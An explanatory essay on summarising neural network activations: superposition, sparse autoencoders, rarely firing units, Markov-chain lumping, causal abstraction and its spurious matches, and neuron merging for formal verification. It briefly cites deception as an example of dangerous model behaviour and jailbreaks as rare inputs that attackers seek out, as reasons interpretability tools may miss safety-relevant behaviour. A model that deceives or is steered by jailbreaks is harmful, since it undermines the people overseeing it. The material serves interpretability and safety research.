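# Coarse-graining and averaging of neural network representations: what summaries preserve and what they hide

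## What it means to summarise a network's internal activity

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of intermediate numbers, and interpretability research tries to explain the network's behaviour by studying those numbers. A large network produces too many to read one at a time, so almost every method begins by reducing them to a smaller summary, such as an average, a few directions or a short list of active concepts. Physicists call this kind of reduction coarse-graining, as when they describe a gas by its temperature and pressure and leave out the positions of its molecules. Temperature works as a summary because the position of one molecule almost never affects anything an engineer measures. Nobody has shown that individual neurons in a language model matter as little, and in some models a single number out of thousands has a very large effect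 on the rest of the computation.

### Neurons, tokens and activations

A typical layer of a network takes in a vector (an ordered list of numbers), multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as one output coordinate of such a multiplication, and its activation as the value it takes on a given input. The activations of a layer's d neurons form a vector, which is a point in a d-dimensional space called the activation space. Researchers also use "activation" for the whole vector, and "unit" for any single coordinate of it.

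Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The transformer, the design current language models use, has one activation vector for each token at each layer, and its attention step copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. A layer of 4,000 units produces 40 billion activation values when the model processes 10,000 texts of 1,000 tokens each.

Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, use "granularity" to mean the size of the parts a method examines, from single neurons up to whole layers. None of the parts defined by the architecture matches the network's representations well. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, review evidence that single neurons and attention heads (the parallel parts of the attention step) each respond to several unrelated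 things, and that some representations seem to span several layers.

### Features and superposition

Much current work starts from features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern across the units of a layer. A neuron that responds to only one property is the special case in which the direction runs along a single axis. The field has no settled definition beyond this. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) provisionally defines a feature as a property that would reliably get its own neuron in a sufficiently large network.

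Experiments by Elhage and colleagues offer an explanation of why neurons in real networks respond to mixtures of features. They trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than a layer has neurons is called superposition. Directions that are not at right angles overlap, so one active feature looks like slight activity in others. This interference does little harm if features rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues left open how far the result applies to large networks.

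Ivanitskiy and colleagues use colours to illustrate the ambiguity that arises when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Suppose a network represents three primaries in two dimensions, with red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). A dark red, with one third red and no green or blue, lands on (1/3, 0). A salmon, with full red and two thirds each of green and blue, lands on the same point. The two colours can be told apart only if no colour may contain more than two primaries, a rule that excludes salmon and white. So the activation vector identifies the features that produced it only if few of them are active at once.

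A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small two-layer network trained on the activations of a larger one to undo superposition. The first layer maps an activation vector x to a long list of feature strengths f₁, f₂, …, which are never negative and mostly zero. The second rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum, x ≈ b + f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where each w is the direction of one feature and b is a constant vector. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the total strength of the features, which keeps the number of active features small. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial language model. The largest had about 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the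 variance of the originals.

### What gets averaged or reduced

The 40 billion numbers from one layer form a three-dimensional array indexed by text, token and unit. Summaries shrink one or more of these dimensions. A researcher can shrink the unit dimension either by removing or merging units or by keeping a few directions that each combine many units.

| Reduced side | Typical operation | Detail that drops out |
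|---|---|---|
| Units | Merge similar neurons or delete weak ones | Differences between merged neurons, and the work of the deleted ones |
| Directions | Keep only the directions along which activations vary most | Everything at right angles to those directions |
| Tokens | Pool the vectors or scores of a text's tokens into one | Which token carried the signal, and often how strong it was |
| Examples | Average over many texts of one kind | Differences among texts of that kind |

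Methods often combine these. One common way to find the direction of a concept is to average activations over the tokens of each text, average the results separately for texts with and without the concept, and subtract one average from the other. An SAE fits the scheme less neatly, because it turns thousands of units into millions of features. Its description of any one token is short because only a few features are active, but researchers who want a shorter account still group related features into broader concepts.

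### What a summary has to specify

A claim that a summary is accurate must specify the observable, meaning the behaviour or measurement the summary is supposed to preserve. It must also specify the set of inputs and whether the summary is accurate on average or in the worst case.

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) include the observable and an error budget among the inputs to any coarse-graining scheme. The choice of observable matters because a summary can preserve one observable well and another badly. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with the output of an SAE that had 16 million features. The SAE was trained to reconstruct the activation vector, but with its output substituted in, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining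 compute.

A summary of a network's activity also depends on the text used to make it. Sharkey and colleagues describe work by other researchers who trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same model with different text. The SAEs trained on general web-style text mostly lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations had them. Sharkey and colleagues set a high standard by counting the ability to predict a network's behaviour even on arbitrary inputs as one form of understanding it.

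Let e(x) be the size of the error that a summary makes in the observable on input x. An average-case score limits the mean of e(x) over a sample, while a worst-case bound limits e(x) for every x in a stated set. A worst-case bound therefore also limits the mean over that set, but a limit on the mean still allows large errors on a few inputs. If the mean error is m, the share of inputs with an error of t or more can be as large as m/t but no larger (Markov's inequality). For example, a mean of 0.025 is compatible with an error of 2,500 on one input in 100,000.

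The two standards give different limits on superposition. Ivanitskiy and colleagues asked how many of n features can be active at once in a layer of d neurons before a simple readout (a matrix multiplication, a constant shift and ReLU) misidentifies the active set. If features switch on at random and their directions are well spread out, the readout succeeds with high probability as long as the expected number of active features stays well below d/log n. If the readout must succeed on every possible combination of active features, the limit is of order √d. With n fixed, a hundred times more neurons allows roughly a hundred times more simultaneous features by the first standard but only ten times more by the second.

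Greenspan and colleagues want interpretability tools to guarantee that changes in the discarded detail cannot shift a chosen observable by more than a stated amount. They call this separation of scales. They consider a strict guarantee the ideal and a probabilistic one a reasonable goal. They say current tools provide neither, because they optimise for reconstruction accuracy or readability and guarantee nothing about what they miss.

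### A unit that almost never fires

If a unit's activation is 50 on one in every 100,000 inputs and 0 on the rest, its mean is 50/100,000, or 0.0005, and its variance is about 50²/100,000, or 0.025. An ordinary unit in the same layer might have a variance of 1, which is forty times larger, so a ranking by variance would place the rarely active unit below it. If the layer has 1,000 such ordinary units, deleting the rarely active one preserves 99.9975% of the total variance.

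Replacing the unit by its mean looks just as harmless on average. The squared error is about 0.025 over all inputs, a fortieth of the error from doing the same to an ordinary unit. On the one input where the unit fires, the squared error is about 2,500. Nearly all the error therefore falls on a single input, which is the extreme case that Markov's inequality permits. Whether this matters depends on the weights that later layers apply to the unit's output. If those layers barely use the unit, deleting it does no damage. If a value of 50 is enough to switch the network's output from one answer to another, the summary omits the cause of that switch, and the omission can't be detected from the mean or the variance.

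Among the usual statistics, only the maximum reveals a unit that outputs 50 on one input in 100,000 and zero on the rest. An ordinary unit with a bell-shaped distribution and a variance of 1 seldom exceeds 5 even over 100,000 inputs, so a value of 50 stands out. But this works only if the sample contains the rare input. The chance that 10,000 random inputs all miss it is 0.99999 to the power 10,000, or about 90%, and in those samples the unit outputs only zeros and appears unused. A researcher needs about 300,000 inputs for a 95% chance of including it at least once. Rescaling every unit to the same variance would keep this one from ranking low because of its small variance, but it wouldn't help when the sample misses the rare input.

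SAE research has a version of this problem. Templeton and colleagues labelled a feature dead if it never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, and about 65% of the features in their largest SAE were dead by this definition. They expected better training to reduce the number, which suggests that many of these features are failures of training. But a feature that fires independently on one token in 100 million would also be silent in about nine out of ten such samples. Rare concepts may also never get a feature. Templeton and colleagues found that a concept's chance of having its own feature depends closely on how often the concept occurs in the training text. They estimated that a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion live features.

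The rare unit is a constructed case, but evidence from real models supports its central assumption that one coordinate can matter far more than its size suggests. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked at the vector that enters an early layer of LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small open language model with 2,048 coordinates per token. In their example, one coordinate of the first token was about 8.8 and every other was below 2 in size. That coordinate triggers outputs that can reach about 400. When they fed the layer random vectors, the huge outputs appeared if they moved the largest value into this coordinate, but not if they moved it into either of two others. They found a coordinate with this role in all six models they examined.

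An average can still be a good summary of activations that have large effects. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies huge activations, which often number fewer than ten among tens of millions. In LLaMA2-7B, setting four of them to zero cut average accuracy on five tasks from about 69% to 37%, but setting them to their mean over 100 texts barely changed accuracy. The largest had a mean of about 2,557 and a standard deviation of only 141, so the mean was a good substitute on every text. These activations occur at few positions in the network but on practically every input, so even a small sample contains them. The constructed unit's average is misleading because the unit is rare among inputs.

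### Which behaviour counts as safety-relevant

When judging a summary, safety-relevant behaviour means behaviour that is harmful, possibly rare, and not known in advance. Greenspan and colleagues use a similar definition. They call behaviour dangerous if it significantly violates stated safety requirements, give deception as their example, and add that one might also try to bound any anomalous or low-probability behaviour. Templeton and colleagues use "safety-relevant" more loosely, for features plausibly connected to ways AI systems cause harm. They warn against reading much into the existence of such features, since a model can represent the idea of lying without ever lying.

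Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that training makes a model behave well on average over its training data, but the model may still produce very bad outputs on very rare inputs. An event much rarer than 1/n will almost never appear in a sample of n random inputs, so counting occurrences cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Some researchers try to estimate such probabilities by fitting a distribution to the activations and extrapolating.

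A harder problem is that the researcher does not know in advance which behaviour to look for. A researcher who did could make it the observable, collect inputs that produce it, and check that the summary preserves it. Without that knowledge, the researcher samples whatever text is at hand, and the summary keeps whatever is common or large in that text. Cirillo and colleagues note that nothing guarantees that an SAE contains the concept an analyst wants to examine, which makes it difficult to suppress an unwanted behaviour through its features. Input frequencies can also change after the analysis. Users search for jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, and Wu and Hilton give these as a case in which rare inputs become much more likely. An attacker can send only inputs of a kind that made up one in 100,000 of the researcher's sample.

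## When a coarse description is complete in itself

Under some conditions, a researcher can discard detail without any error, even on rare inputs. The simplest such condition comes from the theory of Markov chains, systems that move randomly between states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Interpretability researchers mostly use a related condition, causal abstraction, which also covers what happens when someone changes the system from outside.

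### Merging the states of a Markov chain

Suppose a researcher sorts the states of a Markov chain into groups and records only the current group. Kemeny and Snell's textbook *Finite Markov Chains* (1960) shows that the groups form a Markov chain of their own, whatever the starting state, if and only if, for every pair of groups, all states in one have the same total probability of moving into the other at the next step. Such a grouping is called lumpable. States in a group can still differ in other ways. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chain with three states, a, b and c, whose transition probabilities have six free parameters. Merging a and b requires only one equation to hold, that both have the same probability of moving to c.

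Suppose a coarse description merges two states, A and B, where A leads to a harmful state with probability 0.01 and B does so with probability 0.9. If the system is in A 99% of the time and in B 1% of the time, the merged state leads to harm with probability 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.0189, which is nearly twice the probability for A and about a fiftieth of the probability for B. The merged probability also depends on how often the system is in each state. It would be 0.455 if the system were in each half the time, and 0.9 if an attacker could put the system in B every time.

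The mix can shift even if nobody interferes. If the system stays in its current state whenever it avoids harm, one harmless step cuts the share of B from 1% to about 0.1%, and the chance of harm at the next step falls to about 0.011. The time already spent in the merged state helps predict what happens next, so the merged process is no longer a Markov chain.

For some groupings of states, the current group predicts the next one as well as the full history of groups does, but only under certain starting conditions. This property is called weak lumpability. Rosas and colleagues describe a chain with four states. From states 1 and 3 the system moves to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and from states 2 and 4 it moves to 3 or 4 with equal probability. If states 1 and 2 form one group, states 3 and 4 form another, and the system is equally likely to start in any state, the sequence of groups looks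 exactly like tosses of a fair coin. Yet state 1 always leads to the group {1, 2}, and state 2 always leads to {3, 4}. Someone who knows the exact state can therefore predict the next group with certainty, or choose it if they can set the state, but no amount of data about the groups alone would reveal this.

### Three kinds of closure

Rosas and colleagues extend these ideas to processes with memory. They define three ways in which a coarse process Z, computed from a detailed process X, can be self-contained.

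Z is informationally closed if the past of X predicts the future of Z no better than the past of Z does. In symbols, I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z), where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

A coarse description Z of a system X is causally closed if two ways of grouping the past match one to one. The first groups together all pasts of X that give the same probabilities for the future of Z, which keeps all and only the detailed distinctions that affect Z. The second groups the pasts of Z by the same rule. Rosas and colleagues compare this to software, where the result of computing c = a + b depends on the values of a and b and not on the electrons in the transistors. The survey *Emergence* (2025) explains that, in practice, a person can then control the system at the coarse level without any knowledge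 of the levels below.

Computational closure is defined using the smallest machine that predicts a process from its own past. Each state of this machine is a group of pasts that share a predicted future. A coarse description Z of a process X is computationally closed if merging states of X's machine produces Z's machine. A researcher then gets the same machine whether they simplify the data before building it or build it from the full data and then merge its states.

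Rosas and colleagues proved that informational and causal closure are equivalent. If Z depends only on the current state of X, both also imply computational closure, but computational closure does not imply either of them, as the four-state chain shows. Its coin-toss sequence needs only a one-state machine, and merging all the states of any machine produces one. The grouping is therefore computationally closed, even though the exact state predicts what the groups cannot. Computational closure can also fail when a system departs from its usual distribution of states. Causal closure still holds in that case, so it is the more useful guarantee against inputs that an attacker selects.

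At least one kind of neural network has an exactly closed summary. A Hopfield network is a simple model of memory in which each neuron has the value +1 or −1 and the network stores several patterns of such values. Rosas and colleagues define an overlap for each stored pattern by multiplying each neuron's current value by its value in the pattern and averaging over all neurons. The overlap is 1 if the current activity equals the pattern and −1 if it is the exact opposite. To get the total input to a neuron, multiply each pattern's value at that neuron by the pattern's overlap, and add the results. The overlaps therefore determine all the probabilities for the next step, so five numbers are enough for a network of 1,000 neurons and five patterns. This works because the designer builds the weights out of the patterns, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that such a summary exists.

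A closed summary can still be useless. A summary that assigns the same number to every state is closed but carries no information about the state. If one part of a system is pure noise, a summary that keeps only the noise is also closed. A researcher still has to check that the summary includes the observable. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is hard to apply to data from large systems, because the predictive machines can become very large.

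Closure also differs from similarity, which many simplification methods rely on. An untested proposal on the blog Fruit of Preterition distinguishes merging parts of a network that respond alike from merging states that lead to the same future behaviour. Two states can look almost identical and still lead to different outcomes, as A and B might.

### Intervening before or after summarising

Researchers can set any activation in a network to any value and observe the result. Causal abstraction uses such changes to test a summary. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines causal abstraction, building on work by Rubenstein and colleagues (2017) and by Beckers and Halpern (2019).

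A causal model consists of variables and a rule that computes each variable from others. An intervention replaces one or more of the rules, for example by fixing a variable at 1. Let L be a detailed model and H a simpler one. A map τ translates states of L into states of H, and a map ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. H is an abstraction of L if, for every allowed intervention i,

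τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)).

Intervening on the detailed model L and then summarising must give the same result as summarising and then making the matching intervention on the simple model H. Mathematicians say that the two operations commute. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, also requires each variable of H to correspond to its own separate set of variables in L.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small hand-built network that takes two pairs of inputs, each input 0 or 1, and decides whether both pairs match or neither does. The simple model has a variable B₁ that is 1 if the first two inputs match, a variable B₂ that is 1 if the last two match, and an output C that is 1 if B₁ equals B₂. Two hidden units in the network correspond to B₁. Their activations are equal when the first two inputs match and unequal when they don't.

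Suppose neither pair matches, so B₁ = B₂ = 0 and C = 1. A researcher sets the two hidden units for the first pair to 0, the value they both have when the inputs match. This switches the network's answer, which translates to C = 0. In the simple model, setting B₁ to 1 while B₂ stays at 0 also gives C = 0. The two interventions give the same result here, and a constructive abstraction requires this in every such case.

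The values for an intervention usually come from the network itself. In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs the network on a source input, copies some of the activations, and pastes them into a run on a different base input. The simple model predicts the resulting output. Geiger and colleagues point out that constructive abstraction covers only interventions within the range of the model's behavior on its input space. An abstraction that is exact on one set of inputs therefore may not hold for activations that only other inputs can produce.

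Trained networks rarely keep a variable in its own set of neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe earlier work on a network trained to compare pairs in this way. Researchers found no set of hidden neurons that matched B₁ or B₂, but the match appeared when they rotated the layer's activation space so that each new axis combined many neurons. They found the rotation with distributed alignment search, which adjusts the axes by gradient descent until swapping values along them changes the output as the algorithm predicts. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of sampled interventions on which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's.

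*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes the goal of sparse autoencoders, too, as finding a causal abstraction. But sparse autoencoders are usually trained without testing whether the abstraction and the network agree under intervention.

### A sum whose manipulation has no single effect

*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) uses total cholesterol to show how a sensible-looking summary can fail this test. In the example, total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it.

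Suppose a patient has an LDL of 130 and an HDL of 50, for a total of 180. Adding 20 to either brings the total to 200, but raising LDL increases the risk and raising HDL lowers it. At the coarse level, both changes are the same intervention, "set total cholesterol to 200", so the simple model can predict only one effect where the detailed model predicts two. No rule for the simple model can fix this, because total cholesterol doesn't record whether LDL or HDL changed.

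Total cholesterol can predict heart disease well in a population where LDL and HDL occur in stable proportions. A drug that raises only HDL changes those proportions, so total cholesterol no longer predicts heart disease in the same way. The sum of two activations has the same weakness. If later layers add one unit's output and subtract the other's, raising the sum can raise or lower the result, depending on which unit changed. The sum is a complete description when later layers use the two units only through their sum, because nothing else about them affects the output.

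### How to measure an approximate abstraction

A trained network will seldom meet an exact condition, so researchers need to measure how far an abstraction falls short. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern extended the theory to such cases in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019). One measures the distance between the results of the two routes for each input and intervention, then combines these distances into a single score by taking their maximum or their expected value under some probability distribution.

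This choice can decide which simple model is best. Suppose a researcher must assign a single rate of harm to the merged state from the earlier example, where the true rates are 0.01 for A and 0.9 for B. The table compares three candidate rates.

| Rate assigned to the merged state | Expected error at a 99 to 1 mix | Maximum error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (correct for A) | 0.009 | 0.890 |
| 0.0189 (the average) | 0.018 | 0.881 |
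| 0.455 (the midpoint) | 0.445 | 0.445 |

The rate with the smallest expected error has the largest maximum error. The true rates are 0.89 apart, so any single rate has a maximum error of at least 0.445. Getting below that requires separating A from B again.

Interchange intervention accuracy is an average over sampled interventions, so it can hide rare failures. Researchers also choose between measuring average and maximum error when they test circuits, the parts of a network they credit with a behaviour. A strict separation of scales requires a limit on the maximum error.

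Rare failures also raise the question of which algorithm a network implements. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that matches the simple model above except on one pair of unequal inputs, which it treats as equal. Strictly speaking, the network implements a more complicated algorithm that includes the exception. They suggest that the simpler algorithm may still explain more, because it is easier to use for prediction and lets a researcher call the exception a mistake. A safety researcher can't set the exception aside so easily, since it may be the behaviour that matters.

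### Mappings flexible enough to match anything

The definition of causal abstraction puts no limit on how complicated the mapping between network and algorithm may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a limit, any network can match any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. The network must solve the task, and its possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, and at every layer some activation vector must lead to each possible output. The order of steps in the algorithm must also fit into the network's layers.

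If every input produces a distinct activation vector, a flexible enough mapping can identify the input from its vector and compute any variable in the algorithm. After an interchange intervention, the mapping can select an activation vector that leads to the required output. Because the mapping then performs the algorithm's computation, a perfect score is little evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

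Sutter and colleagues tested this on a small network trained on a version of the pair-comparison task, using three kinds of mapping, namely individual neurons, rotations, and a reversible neural network that can bend the activation space. With the flexible mapping, the match to an algorithm that computes both equalities was nearly perfect in every layer. With rotations, the match got much worse in the third layer, so a test using only rotations might suggest that the network no longer kept the two results there in a usable form. Even on a network with random weights, the most complex mapping scored above 80%. One algorithm, which copies the first input, stayed near 50% with every kind of mapping. After further experiments, Sutter and colleagues attributed this to a mapping that was still too small.

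They also used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. Only the two largest models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet flexible mappings could align the algorithm with models of every size, and scored 100% even on models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task about 3,000 steps into training, but an eight-layer mapping scored almost perfectly from the start of training. The scores of linear mappings rose roughly as the model got better at the task.

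One answer to this objection is to require mappings to generalise. The theorem only shows that a suitable mapping exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. A mapping they trained on sentences with one set of names failed on sentences with other names. But in the main experiments their mappings did generalise to new examples, so an ordinary held-out test isn't enough to expose the problem. The test examples have to differ systematically from the training examples.

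Another answer is to restrict the mapping. Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a chosen class of mappings, and in 2025 they knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model represents a causal variable non-linearly. Such cases do exist in smaller networks, including recurrent networks that store repeated symbols at different magnitudes along the same direction. Sutter and colleagues argue that a researcher who allows only linear mappings may miss variables that the network encodes in another way, while allowing all mappings makes it possible to find any variable anywhere. They could give no formal reason to favour linear mappings, though they were tempted to because the scores of these mappings followed the model's ability. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which implies that they too can learn part of the task.

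### Spurious matches with linear mappings

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, weakens the case for relying on linearity. It shows that a linear mapping can produce a convincing match by joining two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs by some property and one that controls the output. The researchers call the result a parasite feature.

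One thought experiment adds a neuron g to a language model. It is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, and no later part of the model uses it. Another direction, n, controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive ones giving "are". For a sentence about one man and a sentence about one woman, n might be −1 in both. A researcher could describe the same activations with two new coordinates, u = g and v = n − g, which is an invertible linear change. For the man, u = −1 and v = 0. For the woman, u = 1. If the researcher copies the woman's u into the man's sentence and leaves v at 0, then g becomes 1 and n, which equals v + g, also becomes 1, so the verb changes to "are". The experiment seems to show that gender controls verb number, although the model never uses g.

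Sutter and colleagues used mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations to find such features in real models. In Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, they trained a mapping that made the subject's gender control the verb's number, a dependence linguists would not expect in a competent model of English.

Their other main case involves a variable that researchers had seriously proposed, so it is harder to dismiss. Llama 3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with about 99% accuracy, and a benchmark for interpretability methods suggests it may use a "carry the one" variable. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the slightly more flexible mapping appeared to find it. Sutter and colleagues then removed the two dimensions the mapping had found. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, not much more than when they removed random dimensions. Models can sometimes compensate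 for a missing part, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the dimensions play no role in addition. They also used the same carry signal to shift answers by amounts other than ten.

The argument extends an earlier dispute. In 2024 Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can work through a direction that has no effect on the output in normal use, and called such results interpretability illusions. Wu and colleagues replied that a real representation may partly overlap with such directions, so their involvement doesn't prove a result false. Sutter and colleagues base their objection on the lack of any causal connection between the two directions, which they admit is hard to define for a deep network. They conclude that a real feature must pass the intervention test, but that passing it doesn't prove a feature is real.

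### When two interpretations are the same

Even without such errors, several different algorithms can match the same network under the rules of causal abstraction. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) addresses the narrower question of whether two networks share an interpretation, whatever that interpretation may be. It defines two interpretations as equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other.

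To compare two models, the Congruity algorithm makes variants of each by altering components that play no part in the task. It then checks whether a model's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model, using a measure based on how well a linear transformation turns one set of activations into the other. The score is 1 if the variant is closer only half the time, which means the measure can't distinguish the two models, and 0 if the variant is always closer.

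Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known answers. They wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 transformers for each. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count its elements. Models with the same algorithm scored high. The sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average against each other, but only 0.01 against the counting ones, so the score also reflects partial similarity.

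They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on a sentence-completion task like the one with Juana and Kristi. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for it. The average score was 0.13 between families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, for reasons that remain unclear. If the method holds up, a researcher could study a small model and apply the findings to a large one with the same interpretation.

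The comparison depends on knowing which components the task doesn't use, and Sun and Toneva took this from the earlier studies for the language models. It also relies on a linear measure of similarity, so it leaves open how networks encode their variables. The result covers only this task, and two models that complete these sentences in the same way can still behave differently on other text.

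## Merging and dropping neurons

Researchers can seldom merge neurons in a trained network without error, but the merged network can still support a guarantee if its error only goes in one direction. Researchers in formal verification, which tries to prove properties of a system for every permitted input, use merging in this way. For example, they might want to prove that a collision-avoidance network never advises a turn when the other aircraft is far away. The difficulty of such proofs can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so it helps to work on a smaller network, provided that the proof also holds for the original. Other researchers select neurons by their activation statistics, which doesn't require a property to prove but gives no guarantee.

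### Merging that can only raise the output

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, introduced a rule for merging neurons in ReLU networks under which the smaller network's output is never below the original's. So if the smaller network never outputs more than 10, neither does the original. The rule applies to properties of the form "the output never exceeds c". Adding a few neurons converts many other properties to this form.

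Whether a neuron raises or lowers the output matters here, but a neuron with both positive and negative outgoing weights may do both, along different paths. Elboher and colleagues therefore split each neuron into up to four copies with the same incoming weights and divide its outgoing connections among them. Each copy keeps only connections whose weights have the same sign and that lead to neurons affecting the output in the same direction. The network still computes the same function, but each copy now affects the output in only one direction.

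Two neurons in the same layer can then merge if they have the same type. If both raise the output, the merged neuron takes the larger of their two weights on each incoming connection and the sum of their two weights on each outgoing connection. Its inputs come from an earlier ReLU layer and are never negative, so the larger weights make its activation at least as large as that of either original neuron, and the output cannot fall. If both lower the output, the merged neuron takes the smaller incoming weights.

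For example, suppose a network has two inputs that are never negative and computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂), h₂ = ReLU(3x₁ + x₂), output = h₁ + 2h₂.

At the input (1, 1), h₁ is 3 and h₂ is 4, so the output is 11. The merged neuron is ReLU(3x₁ + 2x₂) with an outgoing weight of 1 + 2 = 3, which gives 3 × 5 = 15. Averaging the incoming weights instead would give ReLU(2x₁ + 1.5x₂) and an output of 3 × 3.5 = 10.5.

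| Network | Output for inputs of 0 or more | At (1, 1) | At (1, 0) | At (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7x₁ + 4x₂ | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| Merged with the larger incoming weights | 9x₁ + 6x₂ | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Merged with average incoming weights | 6x₁ + 4.5x₂ | 10.5 | 6 | 4.5 |

The averaged network is closer to the original at all three inputs, but its output is sometimes too low and sometimes too high. Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1 and we want to prove that the output never exceeds 10.8. The averaged network never outputs more than 10.5, so it appears to prove this, but the original outputs 11 at (1, 1). The network with the larger weights estimates the original poorly, but it can't produce a false proof of this kind.

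The guarantee depends on the inputs being 0 or more. For the input (−1, 1), the original network outputs 1, while the network with the larger weights outputs 0, because a larger weight on a negative input lowers the sum.

### Undoing merges that lose too much

In the example, an upper bound of 15 proves that the output never exceeds 16, but not that it never exceeds 12. If a researcher tries to prove the limit of 12, the verification program returns a counterexample such as (1, 1), where the merged network outputs 15. The original network outputs 11 there, so the counterexample is spurious.

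Elboher and colleagues then refine the merged network by splitting one original neuron off from its group. They use the spurious counterexample to choose a neuron whose incoming weights and activation both changed a lot in the merge. For every input, the refined network's output lies between the outputs of the original and merged networks. They repeat the process until the program proves the property or finds a counterexample that also holds for the original. At worst, they undo every merge and the program verifies the original network. In the two-neuron example, a single split restores the original network, and the limit of 12 then holds.

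Refinement can take many rounds. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) gives a small example in which, on one input, the original network outputs −6, the merged network outputs 6, and a partly refined network still outputs 1. Neither of the smaller networks can be used to prove that the original's output is negative on that input.

Elboher and colleagues tested the loop on 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 hidden neurons (those between the input and output layers). With a limit of 20 hours per problem, it solved 58 of 90 problems, while the same verification program solved 35 without merging. On the problems that both solved, the median time fell from 63,671 seconds to 1,045. But the final networks averaged 385 neurons, counting inputs and outputs, while the originals had 310, because the initial splitting had increased the number of neurons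 up to fourfold. They suggest that these larger networks were easier to verify because many of the original neurons remained merged.

They also posed 900 problems about whether a small change to the input could change the network's advice. On the problems that the program solved both with and without merging, merging cut the median time from about 15 seconds to 0.026 seconds, and the final networks were about a third of the original size. But the program solved only 805 problems with merging, compared with 893 without it.

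### Similar neurons and intervals

Merging neurons loses less if they behave alike. *DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) groups neurons whose activations are close on a sample of inputs. It keeps one neuron from each group with its incoming weights unchanged and gives it the sum of the group's outgoing weights. If the neurons in each group have identical activations on the sample, the smaller network produces the same output as the original on every sampled input.

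This guarantees little about other inputs, as the two-neuron example shows. There, h₁ and h₂ are equal whenever x₂ is twice x₁. If every sampled input has this form, a researcher can delete h₂, give h₁ an outgoing weight of 3, and see no error on the sample. But at (1, 0), the smaller network outputs 3 and the original outputs 7.

Ashok and colleagues derived a bound on the error for the sampled inputs. They also showed how to transfer proofs from the smaller network to the original by widening the range of possible activations at each layer to account for differences between merged neurons. They applied this method to proofs of local robustness, the property that no small change to an image changes its label.

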